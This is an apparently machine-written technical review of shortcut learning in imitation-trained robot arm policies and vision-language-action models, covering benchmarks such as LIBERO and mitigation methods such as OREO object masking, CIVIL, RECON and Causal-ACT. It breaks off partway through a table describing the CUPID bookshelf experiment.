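# Spurious visual cues and ignored instructions in imitation-trained robot manipulation policies

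## How robot arms learn from demonstrations, and what a shortcut is

Robot manipulation is the part of robotics that deals with picking up, moving and using objects with arms and grippers. Many researchers now train robot arms by imitation. A person steers the arm through a task a few dozen times while a computer records the camera images and the arm's motions. A neural network then learns to produce the recorded motions from the images. Roboticists call the trained network a policy. It takes in what the robot observes, and sometimes a written or spoken instruction, and outputs the robot's next actions.

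The recordings show what the demonstrator did but not why. Suppose a red cup stood on the left in every demonstration. A policy that locates the red cup and a policy that always reaches left will make the same motions on this data, and will behave differently only once someone moves the cup. Researchers have found trained policies that depend on the camera angle, the background, an irrelevant object on the table, or the spot where an object used to stand. Some of these policies complete familiar tasks even though the instruction has almost no effect on the arm. A shortcut is a feature the policy relies on that predicts the right action in the training data but does not determine it.

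### Copying recorded actions

The standard training method is behavioral cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes its simplest form as a regression from observations to actions. Each demonstration supplies a long series of pairs, each consisting of an observation $o_t$ at time $t$ and the action $a_t$ that the demonstrator took. The observation usually includes an image from a fixed camera, and often also an image from a camera on the arm's wrist and the proprioceptive state (the robot's readings of its own joint angles or gripper pose). A policy that handles several tasks also receives an instruction $\ell$. The action may be as few as seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper.

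Training then adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$ to minimize its average disagreement with the demonstrator. Leaving out the sum over tasks and time steps, the objective that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, write down is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(o_t,\,\ell,\,a_t)\sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta(o_t,\ell),\,a_t)\big],$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations and $\mathcal{L}$ is some measure of error, such as the absolute difference between predicted and recorded actions.

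This loss is computed only on recorded states. A robot acting on its own makes small errors, drifts into unrecorded states, and makes larger errors there. Liu and colleagues found that the loss can therefore mislead. Of the training methods they compared, one sometimes had the lowest loss but a poor success rate, while another could have the highest loss and succeed more often. The loss also doesn't depend on what the network based its prediction on, so a correct action gets the same score whether the network derived it from the cup or from the wallpaper.

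Most current policies predict a short chunk of future actions. Chi and colleagues' policy takes in the last few observations, predicts a sequence of actions, executes part of it and then takes new observations. Chunks make motion smoother and give errors fewer chances to accumulate, but the arm doesn't respond to new images while it executes them. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, ran a two-armed robot at 25 actions per second in chunks of 25, so the robot could pursue a wrong target for a full second before a new image affected its actions.

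### From a vision-language model to a robot policy

A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts as a vision-language model, a network trained on web images and text to do things like answer questions about pictures. In the usual design, described in *OpenVLA* (2024), a vision encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A small network called a projector maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image patches and the instruction as one sequence. OpenVLA is at the large end, with about 600 million parameters in its vision encoder and 7 billion in its language model. According to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), backbones range from 500 million to 7 billion parameters, and most have 2 to 4 billion.

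Developers then train this backbone further on robot demonstrations (970,000 for OpenVLA), hoping that a network that already connects the word "ketchup" with pictures of ketchup will use that connection when choosing actions. Linking a word in the instruction to the object it names in the current image is called grounding, and behavioral cloning rewards it only if the demonstrations require it.

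VLAs commonly produce actions in one of two ways. OpenVLA sorts each of the seven action numbers into one of 256 bins, assigns each bin a token in the language model's vocabulary, and trains the model to predict the next token, just as in training on text. Other VLAs attach a second, smaller network, called the action expert, which takes the backbone's internal representations as input and outputs continuous numbers.

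Action experts commonly learn by flow matching. A policy that outputs a single best guess can fail when demonstrators did the same task in different ways. If half went around a block on the left and half on the right, the average path runs into the block. Flow matching avoids this averaging by learning to turn random noise into one plausible chunk. In the notation of *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026), let $x_1$ be a demonstrated chunk and $x_0$ a chunk of noise. Training picks a random $t$ between 0 and 1, forms the blend $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$, and penalizes the squared error in the network's prediction of the velocity $x_1-x_0$, the direction from noise to data. The network predicts this velocity from $x_t$, $t$ and the backbone's encoding of the images and instruction. At run time, it starts from fresh noise and follows its predicted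 velocities; the model in *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) does so in ten steps of size 0.1. If the images alone are enough to predict the velocity, the network can minimize the loss while ignoring the instruction.

A handful of models recur in the experiments on shortcuts:

- Diffusion Policy has no pretrained language model. It learns its vision network from scratch and produces actions by removing noise from a random sequence, a close relative of flow matching.
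- OpenVLA is the 7-billion-parameter open model described above, which predicts one time step of actions at a time.
- OpenVLA-OFT is OpenVLA after Kim and colleagues' fine-tuning recipe: it outputs a whole chunk in one pass, as continuous numbers, and trains on the plain absolute error.
- π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, joins a 3-billion-parameter backbone to a 300-million-parameter action expert and predicts 50 actions per chunk.
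- π0.5 is its successor, with a similar division of labor and more diverse training data.
- SmolVLA is a much smaller model that normally keeps its vision-language backbone frozen while its action expert learns.
- GR00T is NVIDIA's line of VLAs. In version N1.7 the action module has 32 layers, and by default only every fourth one draws on the words of the instruction.

### LIBERO, and how far memorizing goes

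Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark. Liu and colleagues built it to study robots that learn one task after another, and supplied 50 human-steered demonstrations for each of its 130 tasks. VLA researchers have since put it to another use. They typically train on all ten tasks of a suite together and then test on the same ten. Four suites are standard:

- Spatial asks for a black bowl on a plate. The scene holds two identical bowls, and only position tells the right one from the other. *AxisGuide* (2026) maps one typical region for the target bowl in each of the ten tasks.
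- Object asks for a different grocery item each time, with instructions that *TGRPO* (2025) lists, such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket".
- Goal keeps the same objects in the same arrangement throughout and changes only what the robot should do with them.
- Long consists of ten longer tasks with several steps each.

Scores on these suites are now very high. Kim and colleagues raised OpenVLA's average from 76.5% to 97.1%. The last part of that gain, from 95.3%, came with two extra inputs, the wrist camera and the proprioceptive state. But the test scenes hardly differ from the training scenes, which limits what these scores can show. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test task has the same instruction, background, objects and success criterion as the training task, and only the starting positions shift slightly. In an example scene file from the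 original LIBERO paper, a bowl is placed somewhere in a square about 5 centimeters on a side, always at the same rotation.

To score above 90%, a policy needs to do little more than identify which of ten tasks it faces and replay that task's usual motion, with a small visual correction near the end. Zhou and colleagues conclude that today's high scores largely reflect this kind of recall, since the same models fall to near zero after several modest changes to the scene. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, a wider audit by Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), lists solvability by shortcuts as one of four ways a benchmark can fail to measure manipulation ability. LIBERO fails more than one of the audit's diagnostics.

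In Spatial, the memorizing policy might identify its task from the layout alone, without using the instruction. A policy has a scene shortcut if it does the task it learned to associate with a scene, whatever the instruction says. This shortcut doesn't work in the Goal suite, because all ten tasks start from the same arrangement. A policy with no access to the instruction could do little better than guess there, and would succeed about one time in ten. OpenVLA-OFT scores 97.9% on Goal and π0 scores 95.8%, so the instruction must be having some effect on both.

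A policy can respond to the instruction without using it as intended. Ten fixed sentences can serve as ten labels, each of which retrieves one stored motion. A policy has an instruction shortcut if it uses the instruction to recall where the named object stood in training, instead of finding the object in the image. Such a policy would still do well on LIBERO-Goal. Liu and colleagues found a hint of this in the first LIBERO experiments, where policies given an embedding of the full task description did no better than policies given an embedding of a bare task ID.

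### A formal definition

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, define a visual shortcut with four variables. $T$ is the task that the instruction specifies. $U$ is the task-relevant visual information, such as where the cup stands. $Z$ is a visual cue with no bearing on the task, such as the camera angle, and $A$ is the desired action. The full image is $X=(U,Z)$. A shortcut becomes possible when $T$ and $Z$ are statistically dependent in the training set:

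$$I_{\text{train}}(T;Z)>0.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another and is zero exactly when the two are independent. The intended policy is $\pi(A\mid U,T)$, and the shortcut policy, $\pi(A\mid U,Z)$, uses the cue in place of the instruction.

Take the extreme case of two equally common tasks, each filmed by its own camera. The camera angle then carries one full bit about the task, which is all there is to know. On every training example the two policies have the same information and can reach the same loss, and more demonstrations of the same kind will never separate them. Which one the network ends up with depends on other things, such as which pattern it learns more easily. (Real datasets drift toward this extreme when laboratories pool narrow collections, as Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning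 in Generalist Robot Policies*, derive.)

Xing and colleagues' own definition is broader. They put every factor that causally influences the correct action, including the instruction, into $u$ and everything else into $v$, and call it a shortcut whenever the policy's output depends on $v$. This also covers a distractor (an object irrelevant to the task) that draws the arm away from the target. The instruction shortcut fits neither definition neatly, because the instruction does matter to the task. The problem there is a dependence between $T$ and part of $U$. Each named object always stood in its own fixed place, so the policy could predict the place from the name alone and ignore the image.

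Causal confusion, a related term from imitation learning, is when a policy acts on something that correlates with the expert's action instead of on its cause. Kim and colleagues saw a likely case in RDT-1B, another VLA, when it had to scoop food into a bowl. After failing to place the bowl, the robot sometimes went on to pour into empty space. In the demonstrations, an arm in that pose always had a bowl beneath it. Kim and colleagues suspect that the policy relied more on its proprioceptive state than on its cameras.

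### The crossed test

Two policies that agree on all the training data will disagree once somebody breaks the correlation. A crossed test does this by pairing the cue from one training task with the instruction or object of another. Suppose a cup and a sponge lie on a table. Camera A filmed every demonstration of "pick up the cup", and camera B filmed every demonstration of "pick up the sponge". There are four possible pairings:

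| Camera | Instruction | In training? | Sound policy | Shortcut policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cup | yes | cup | cup |
| B | sponge | yes | sponge | sponge |
| A | sponge | no | sponge | cup |
| B | cup | no | cup | sponge |

Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on two tasks, each paired with its own camera viewpoint, and tested it on a physical arm. When they gave the instruction for the second task but used the camera viewpoint from the first, the arm carried out the first task.

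The last column makes the test informative, because a drop in success alone has many possible causes. For example, the unfamiliar view may spoil the grasp even though the arm was headed for the correct object. Gerigk and colleagues therefore count successes and shortcuts separately. In a simulated two-camera test on LIBERO Spatial, they record a shortcut when the gripper first closes nearer to the wrong bowl's location. With the two viewpoints far apart, π0 succeeded in 0% of crossed episodes and took the shortcut in 99%. SmolVLA succeeded in 10%, down from 62% on the pairings it had trained on, but its shortcut rate was 0%. Anyone looking only at success would have given both models the same diagnosis, which would have been wrong for SmolVLA.

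Even the arm's choice of object has to be compared with chance. With two objects on the table, an arm that picks at random goes to the wrong one half the time, so a shortcut rate near 50% would be weak evidence of a shortcut, while 99% would be strong. Kim and colleagues trained a two-armed robot to scoop one of three named foods or put one of three named items into a pot. When they left out a component that uses the instruction to rescale the image features, the arm approached the named target in 33% of trials, the rate expected from random choice. They attribute this to spurious visual features. The result is good evidence that the arm was no longer following the instruction, though the estimate is rough because it comes from 12 trials on one task and 24 on the other. It does not identify which visual feature, if any, the arm was following instead.

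## Object-aware regularization: hiding whole objects during training

When nobody knows which visual feature a policy depends on, one option is to hide each object some of the time during training, so that the policy can't depend on any single one. Park, Seo and colleagues used this idea in a training method called OREO in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021). They tested it on Atari games and in a driving simulator, not on robot arms.

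The motivating example is the game Pong, where a policy cloned from ordinary screens played badly when the score display was blanked out. A policy trained on screens without the score played well with or without it. The rest of the image therefore held enough information to learn the game, but the first policy had still relied on the score.

### From image regions to codes

OREO first trains a vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), a network that compresses an image into a grid of discrete codes and then redraws the image from them. Its encoder $g$ turns the image $s_t$ into $L$ vectors $h_{t,1},\dots,h_{t,L}$, one for each region of the image. A codebook holds $K$ prototype vectors $e_1,\dots,e_K$, and each region gets the index of the nearest prototype:

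$$q(t,i)=\underset{k\in\{1,\dots,K\}}{\arg\min}\;\|h_{t,i}-e_k\|_2 .$$

A decoder reconstructs the image from the chosen prototypes alone. Training minimizes the reconstruction error, plus two terms that pull the prototypes and the encoder's vectors toward each other. Park and colleagues used 512 prototypes.

This process uses no object labels. The decoder receives only the codes, so regions that look different need different codes, while regions that look alike can share one. Park and colleagues plotted the codes for eight games and found that the paddles in Pong had the same or similar codes, as did the carrots in Gopher. OREO therefore treats all regions with the same code as one object. The match is approximate because similar codes are still separate codes, so OREO may hide one part of an object and leave another part visible.

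### The masking rule

The second stage is behavioral cloning. The policy $\pi$ gets its image features from an encoder $f$, which starts as a copy of $g$ and continues to learn. For each training image, OREO draws one random bit $m_k$ per code, which is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. Each region then takes the bit that belongs to its code:

$$M_t=(m_{q(t,1)},\,m_{q(t,2)},\dots,m_{q(t,L)}).$$

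The loss is the usual cloning loss with this mask applied to the features:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OREO}}(s_t,a_t,M_t)=-\log \pi\big(a_t\mid f(s_t)\odot M_t\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each region's features by that region's bit. During training, OREO also scales the surviving features by $1/(1-p)$ to match the average feature size at test time, when it hides nothing. The default $p$ is 0.5.

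For example, suppose a tabletop image has twelve regions and four codes: 1 for bare table, 2 for the cup the robot should grasp, 3 for an irrelevant red box, and 4 for the gripper. Suppose also that the random draw sets $m_3$ to 0 and the other three bits to 1.

$$q=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&3&3\\4&1&3&3\\1&2&2&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\Rightarrow\quad M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

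All four regions of the box disappear together in half of all draws. Ordinary dropout removes features independently. Even if it removed whole regions at the same rate, all four box regions would disappear in only one draw out of 16, and some piece of the box would remain in the other 15. Dropout actually removes individual numbers within each region, which makes a complete disappearance far rarer. Cutout, another common method, blanks out a random square of the image. The square can cover a compact box by chance, but more often it leaves an edge showing or covers the cup as well. It also can't hide two separated copies of the same object without covering everything between them.

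### What random hiding teaches the policy

Suppose the cup and the red box each predict the demonstrated action perfectly. When OREO hides the box, a policy that has learned to use only the box loses its only cue, so its loss rises and it learns to use the cup too. In this way, OREO spreads the policy's attention over all objects.

With $p=0.5$, a quarter of the draws hide the box and keep the cup, but another quarter hide the cup and keep the box, which trains the policy to act on the box. OREO keeps a policy from relying exclusively on a nuisance object, but it can't identify which object is the nuisance. Park and colleagues list as a limitation that their method doesn't deduce cause and effect. They consider attention to all objects a reasonable substitute while extracting causal variables from raw images remains an open problem.

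Masking an object's region also removes less information about the object than the example suggests. OREO masks the encoder's output, where each region's features already contain information from its surroundings. Based on the layer sizes Park and colleagues list, one region's features can depend on a window about 70 pixels wide in an 84-by-84-pixel image. Since $f$ continues to learn during cloning, it could encode information about the box in the features of the neighboring table. *SCAP* (2026), which masks random tokens while pretraining a VLA's action expert, includes the same warning about its unmasked visual features.

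### The Atari experiments

Park and colleagues used 27 Atari games. Their demonstrations were the last 20 or 50 recorded episodes of a reinforcement-learning agent, or between 24,000 and 170,000 frames per game. In the "confounded" version, they drew the agent's previous action on the screen as a small number. Because experts often repeat actions, a policy can learn to copy this number as a shortcut, but the shortcut fails when the policy plays on its own and its mistakes affect later frames. Each policy received a single frame at a time.

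Scores are human-normalized, so that 0% corresponds to random play and 100% to a human player. Each is an average over eight training runs.

| Method | What it does during training | Confounded: mean | Confounded: median | Original: mean | Original: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | nothing extra | 73.2% | 44.1% | 82.0% | 46.7% |
| Dropout | drops single features | 79.0% | 47.4% | 91.5% | 53.3% |
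| DropBlock | drops blocks of neighboring features | 91.7% | 49.8% | 99.0% | 47.7% |
| Cutout | blanks a square of the image | 69.5% | 42.0% | 75.0% | 42.9% |
| RandomShift | shifts the image by a few pixels | 88.1% | 47.6% | 91.7% | 47.3% |
| OREO | drops all regions that share a code | 105.6% | 51.2% | 114.9% | 53.6% |

OREO had the best score on 15 of the 27 confounded games. Two methods built on causal inference did worse than plain cloning on these games. CCIL averaged 71.7% without interacting with the game, and CRLR scored below random play. OREO also beat two inverse-reinforcement-learning methods on most of six games, although those methods could interact with the games for 20 million steps.

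OREO's lead over DropBlock is only 1.4 points on the median confounded game, smaller than its lead in the mean, so a few games with large gains account for most of the difference in means. In the original version of DemonAttack, OREO scored zero in all eight runs, while plain cloning averaged 239 points.

It's also not clear how much of OREO's gain comes from resisting the planted cue. Drawing the previous action on the screen lowered plain cloning's mean by 8.8 points and OREO's by 9.3. OREO plays better in both versions, but by this crude measure the added shortcut hurt both methods about equally. OREO may be helping with natural shortcuts already in the original games, like the score in Pong. Random hiding may also be partly just good general regularization. RandomShift hides no objects and still gained 15 points on the confounded games.

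### Driving and ablations

The second test used CARLA, a driving simulator, with 150 demonstrations in daytime weather. OREO raised the success rate from 75% to 87% on straight roads and from 43% to 70% on routes with one turn. It also raised the rate from 17% to 36% on full navigation and from 18% to 30% with moving obstacles. Ordinary dropout reached 30% and 26% on the last two tasks. The results varied by 5 to 10 points between the four training runs, so OREO's advantage over dropout on those two tasks is uncertain.

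Several ablations help to show what OREO depends on:

- **How much to hide.** Among drop probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, higher values did better on eight confounded games.
- **How many codes.** Codebooks that were too small or too large both hurt performance.
- **Learning the features.** On eight games, plain cloning on top of the frozen VQ-VAE features averaged 41.3%, against 70.8% for ordinary cloning and 100.1% for OREO. Features learned for redrawing an image evidently miss details that matter for acting.
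- **Amount of data.** OREO beat plain cloning at every dataset size, but with only five demonstrations it lost its advantage over dropout and DropBlock. Park and colleagues attribute this to unstable VQ-VAE training on little data.

They also tried DropBottleneck, which discards information that doesn't help predict a chosen target. With the expert's action as the target, it beat OREO on one of four games and lost on the other three. They point out that such a filter can't be expected to remove a shortcut, because a shortcut helps predict the action. For a similar reason, testing a policy on held-out demonstrations does little to reveal a shortcut. In confounded Pong, accuracy on held-out demonstrations didn't track the game score.

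*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani et al., 2025) retested OREO on 15 Atari games with demonstrations from human players. OREO's average gain over plain cloning was 13.0% on the normal games and 11.3% on the confounded ones, and it did worse than plain cloning on four confounded games. The paper's own method, also called GABRIL, uses eye tracking to train the network to respond most strongly where the player was looking. It matched OREO's 13.0% gain on the normal games and reached 27.1% on the confounded ones. Knowing which objects matter seems to help more than attending to all of them evenly, at least when someone has planted a misleading cue. Combining the two methods raised the gains to 21.9% on the normal games and 29.3% on the confounded ones.

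### What carries over to robot arms

Park and colleagues name robotic manipulation as a possible use for OREO. The basic argument carries over, because OREO can remove the kind of distractor that predicts the action in every demonstration. Several features of tabletop manipulation make the transfer less certain.

OREO's grid may be too coarse for small objects in robot scenes. Its neighboring regions lie 8 pixels apart in an 84-pixel image, roughly a tenth of the image's width. This suits large, flat-colored game sprites, but a small mug might share its region with a patch of table, and the code would then describe both. Two bowls that look the same, as in LIBERO-Spatial, would probably share a code and disappear together even though only one is the target. *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (2026) found a related problem in robot policies that sort image features into a fixed number of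 object slots. These policies failed mainly because several objects merged into one slot or because there were too few slots.

Hiding the target could do more harm in manipulation than in a game. If the cup is always in the same place and OREO hides it, the policy can still lower its loss by memorizing that place. Those training examples would then encourage the policy to reach from memory. No one has measured this effect for OREO, but the risk is a reason to hide only the distractors.

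Robot researchers have edited whole objects in an arm's training images. *RoboAgent* (2023) used edits that changed the object the arm was handling and edits that painted over randomly chosen background objects. Pakdamansavoji, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing object-level hiding in *Improving Robotic Manipulation Robustness via NICE Scene Surgery*. Their system, NICE, finds the objects in each training image, uses the instruction to identify the target, and removes, retextures or replaces some of the others while leaving the target unchanged. The team fine-tuned π0 on four datasets and tested each resulting policy in 216 real-world scenarios with 0 to 16 distractors on the table.

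| Training data | Success | Hit a distractor | Reached for the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations without distractors | 47% | 38% | 34% |
| The same, plus demonstrations with 8 distractors | 53% | 22% | 16% |
| The same base, plus real demonstrations at every clutter level | 65% | 27% | 14% |
| The same base, plus NICE's edited images | 64% | 15% | 10% |

The last column is the most relevant to shortcuts. Training on demonstrations edited by NICE lowered wrong reaches from 16% to 10%, about 13 fewer in 216 trials, compared with training on the eight-distractor originals. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hiding objects. Pakdamansavoji and colleagues mixed removal with the two other kinds of edit, and the edited set had 54 samples per skill, up from 9 in the original set.

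*Causal-JEPA* (2026) compares masking whole objects with masking fragments more cleanly. It trains a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop and that a planner can use to choose actions. In Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, planning still worked well when training masked whole objects, even at high masking rates. Masking the same share of random tokens gave little or inconsistent benefit, and masking contiguous tubes through space and time made planning much worse. This supports hiding whole objects rather than fragments, but the network was learning to predict masked objects, not to copy a demonstrator.

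Some cues can't be removed by hiding an object. A change of camera angle alters the whole image, and the proprioceptive state isn't part of the image. For these cues, researchers have dropped entire inputs. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MaskVLA*, fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT with the main camera's image blacked out at random about 10% of the time, so that the policy would learn to use its wrist cameras. Average success on four simulated two-armed tasks rose from 63.0% to 79.8%. Under randomized backgrounds and lighting, it rose by 20 points, but 15 of those came from one task, stacking three bowls, where success rose from 6% to 66%.

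*SLA* (2026) withheld the proprioceptive state instead, to discourage the policy from replaying a trajectory it associates with a given arm pose. Across 50 simulated tasks, withholding the state in 25% of training samples raised average success from 38.1% to 79.2%. Withholding it in half the samples gave 53.9%, and never providing it gave 56.7%. In the Atari ablation, by contrast, hiding more improved results up to the highest rate tested, so a developer can't assume that OREO's drop rate will suit a robot.

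## Planted distractors and background colors in small demonstration sets

OREO hides objects at random because the misleading object is not known in advance. To study a shortcut more closely, researchers can plant one by arranging the demonstrations so that an irrelevant object or color is correlated with the correct action. They then train a policy and test it with that correlation broken. Several teams have done this with robot arms, using as few as four demonstrations.

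### A cup that always stands beside a bowl

*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a robot that should reach for a cup. Because the cup stands beside a bowl in every demonstration, a policy that goes to the spot beside the bowl fits the recordings equally well. The paper argues this with linear algebra, and a small numerical example shows how it works.

Let $c$ be the cup's position along the table in centimeters and $b$ the bowl's. The demonstrator always reaches for the cup, so the correct target is $u=c$. The bowl always stands 10 cm to the right, so $b=c+10$. A linear policy predicts

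$$\hat u = w_c\,c + w_b\,b + w_0 = (w_c+w_b)\,c + 10\,w_b + w_0 .$$

This equals $c$ on every demonstration whenever $w_c+w_b=1$ and $w_0=-10\,w_b$. Nothing in the data constrains $w_b$, so infinitely many weightings fit perfectly. They disagree once the bowl moves:

| $w_c$ | $w_b$ | $w_0$ | Cup at 20, bowl at 30 (as in training) | Cup at 20, bowl at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
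| 0.5 | 0.5 | −5 | 20 | 30 |
| 0 | 1 | −10 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | −1 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

Only the first policy still reaches the cup. In general, the error is $w_b$ times the bowl's displacement from its usual place. Dai and colleagues write the general case as $\hat W=W^*+V$, where $W^*$ holds the true weights and $V$ is any matrix that gives zero when multiplied by the training inputs.

If the inputs are deviations from their training averages, gradient descent from zero weights converges to the even split in the second row. So a policy can give an irrelevant object half the weight without any bias toward that object.

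Even an imperfect correlation can mislead a policy. *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (2026) added irrelevant numbers to the robot's starting state. These numbers had a correlation of 0.9 with the goal during training and none at test time. The paper's regularizer reduced the error of plain behavioral cloning from 7.0 to 3.2 for a simple network and from 5.2 to 2.7 for a diffusion policy. Every other regularizer in the comparison did worse than plain cloning.

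### Asking the teacher to mark what matters

The person giving the demonstrations knows that the bowl is irrelevant. Ramirez Sanchez, Nemlekar and colleagues (2024), in *RECON*, let that person attach a small radio beacon to each relevant object. During the demonstrations, the beacon records the object's position $m$. A feature network $f$ turns the arm's state $x$ and the camera image $y$ into a short vector $\phi=f(x,y)$, and training minimizes

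$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(u\mid x,\phi)+\log h(m\mid\phi)\big].$$

The first term is ordinary cloning. The second rewards features that let another network, $h$, recover the beacon's position. After training, the person removes the beacons.

Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues trained a UR5 arm to carry a piece of toast to a blue plate while a red bowl stood elsewhere on the table. The demonstrations covered only three arrangements of plate and bowl, so a policy could use the bowl's position to help infer where the plate was. They tested the arm on 20 arrangements with the bowl placed at random and averaged the results over three training runs. After four demonstrations, the plain policy's actions depended on both objects and it failed to generalize when the bowl moved, while the RECON policy delivered the toast accurately. The plain policy needed more than six demonstrations to do about as well.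 However, the plate was always at the left or right edge of the table, so an arm that guessed an edge would be right about half the time.

Adding beacons to four demonstrations increased the total time only slightly, from 66.4 seconds to about 75. Attaching the beacon at two plate positions took 4.6 seconds, and another 4 seconds went to "play data", in which a person moved the bowl around while the beacon stayed on the plate. Six demonstrations without beacons would take 99.6 seconds.

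Those 4 seconds of play data may matter more than they seem to, because they rule out a shortcut that the beacon term allows. If the bowl always stands 10 cm from the cup, a network can predict the cup's beacon reading perfectly by finding the bowl and subtracting 10. This shortcut fails on the play data, where the bowl moves while the reading stays the same. Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues found that RECON ignored the bowl best when they trained it with play data.

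Another experiment simulated careless teachers in a task where the robot had to move away from a red object. Putting beacons on a neighboring object still worked better than using none, but putting the beacon on a randomly chosen object before each demonstration worked worse than using none.

CIVIL extends this approach with printed markers and spoken descriptions. When the teacher says, for example, "pick up the cup", a segmentation model finds the named objects, and the software blacks out the rest of the image. The policy learns from these masked images. A second network then learns to compute the same features from the full images, so that the robot needs neither markers nor speech when it works alone. This network can relearn the shortcut, since the full training images still show the bowl in its usual place. Play data would again break the correlation behind the shortcut, but Dai and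 colleagues treat it as optional.

They planted a cue in each of four tasks for a real Franka arm:

| Task | What always held in training | Demonstrations | Test scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stir vegetables or scoop meat | A tomato can stood nearby for vegetables, a sauce bottle for meat | 20 | 40 |
| Press a red button | A yellow cup stood behind the button | 10 | 9 |
| Pick up a cup | A bowl stood in front of the cup | 20 | 16 |
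| Pull a bowl to the center | The bowl held a plastic eggplant and stood behind a plastic carrot | 20 | 24 |

At test time, Dai and colleagues placed the irrelevant objects at random. CIVIL succeeded more often than both alternatives on all four tasks. One alternative, Task-VIOLA, receives image segments of the relevant objects, yet its success rate stayed below 15% on every task. Dai and colleagues attribute this partly to the segmentation model, which often lost track of the objects once the gripper touched them. They ran no test with the planted cues left in place and didn't count how often the arm reached for the planted object. The experiment therefore shows that CIVIL works better in rearranged scenes, but not how many of the other policies' failures came from relying on the planted cues.

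The clearest success rates come from a user study with ten participants, eight of whom had worked with robots before. Each had five minutes per method to teach the arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. They gave about 11 demonstrations without marks and about 9 with them. Attaching the markers took them less than 15 seconds. Dai and colleagues then trained each method on seven minutes of pooled data. CIVIL succeeded in over 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for plain cloning.

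This study had no planted cue, because the other objects were placed at random throughout. In most failures, the arm didn't pick up the cup (48% of tests for plain cloning and 15% for CIVIL), even though the cup always started in the same spot. The marks evidently made the arm more precise, which is useful but different from removing a shortcut.

### Six cubes that disappear

In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to find the irrelevant parts of the observation without having people mark them. Their method, Causal-ACT, builds on ACT (Action Chunking Transformer), a policy that predicts chunks of 100 actions. In simulation, one arm had to pick up a red cube, placed at random in a 20-by-20-centimeter area, and pass it to a second arm. Every demonstration included six other cubes in the same colors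 and positions, and Chen and colleagues removed all six for the test.

Causal-ACT works in two stages:

1. **Training with random masks.** An image encoder produces 153,600 numbers per image. At each training step, the method sets each number to zero with probability one half, and also gives the policy the mask $g$ that records which numbers survived. The policy thus learns to act on many different subsets of the features.
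2. **Searching for a good mask.** The trained policy runs 50 episodes, each with a sampled mask, and receives a reward of up to 4 for touching, lifting, offering and handing over the cube. A linear regression estimates a weight $\omega_i$ for each feature from these rewards. Sampling favors masks with high total weight, $p(g)\propto\exp\langle\omega,g\rangle$, and the final policy keeps the most probable mask.

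The success rates below are averages over three training runs, with 50 test episodes each:

| Method | Six cubes present: touched | Lifted | Handed over | Cubes removed: touched | Lifted | Handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 99% | 96% | 89% | 87% | 54% | 23% |
| Causal-ACT | 96% | 96% | 96% | 88% | 84% | 82% |

*What Matters, When?* (2026) cites this result as evidence that ACT can exploit irrelevant distractor correlations. The policy's output did depend on something irrelevant, so this is a shortcut in Xing and colleagues' broad sense, but the six cubes weren't a proxy for the target's position. They never changed, so they carried no information about where the red cube was, and plain ACT still touched the red cube in 87% of episodes without them. The policy could instead treat them as a constant. In the linear example, an input that always equals 1 is interchangeable with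 $w_0$, and removing it shifts every prediction by a fixed amount. A small shift would spoil lifts and handovers more than touches, which is consistent with the table.

It's also doubtful that the search identified the causal features. Fifty rewards can't determine 153,600 weights, for the same reason that the cup demonstrations can't determine $w_b$. A randomly chosen mask raised the handover rate from 23% to 48%, and the selected mask raised it to 82%. Random masking during training therefore accounts for about two fifths of the gain, though the search did find something useful. But the paper doesn't specify whether the six cubes were on the table during the 50 episodes. If they were, relying on them wouldn't have reduced a policy's reward.

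Keeping all the features gave only 2%. The policy was never trained on unmasked images, and Causal-ACT, unlike OREO, doesn't rescale the features it keeps.

More varied demonstrations worked better still. Chen and colleagues trained plain ACT on scenes with one to six distractors in varying colors and positions. When every number of distractors was equally likely, the handover rate without distractors was 91%. When every scene had six, the rate was 34%. Varying the distractors' colors and positions therefore helped much less than sometimes leaving most of them out. But someone has to produce the extra demonstrations, which takes little work with a scripted simulator and a lot with a real arm.

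### A bookshelf and its background

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, planted a weaker correlation on a real Franka arm. The robot had to take a target book off a shelf. If the book stood alone, a horizontal pull worked. If another book lay on top, the robot had to pull vertically to keep the top book from falling. The 120 demonstrations fell into three groups:

| Demonstrations | Book on top | Background | Correct pull |
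|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | White | Horizontal |
| 20 | Yes | White | Vertical |
| 40 | Yes | Dark | Vertical |

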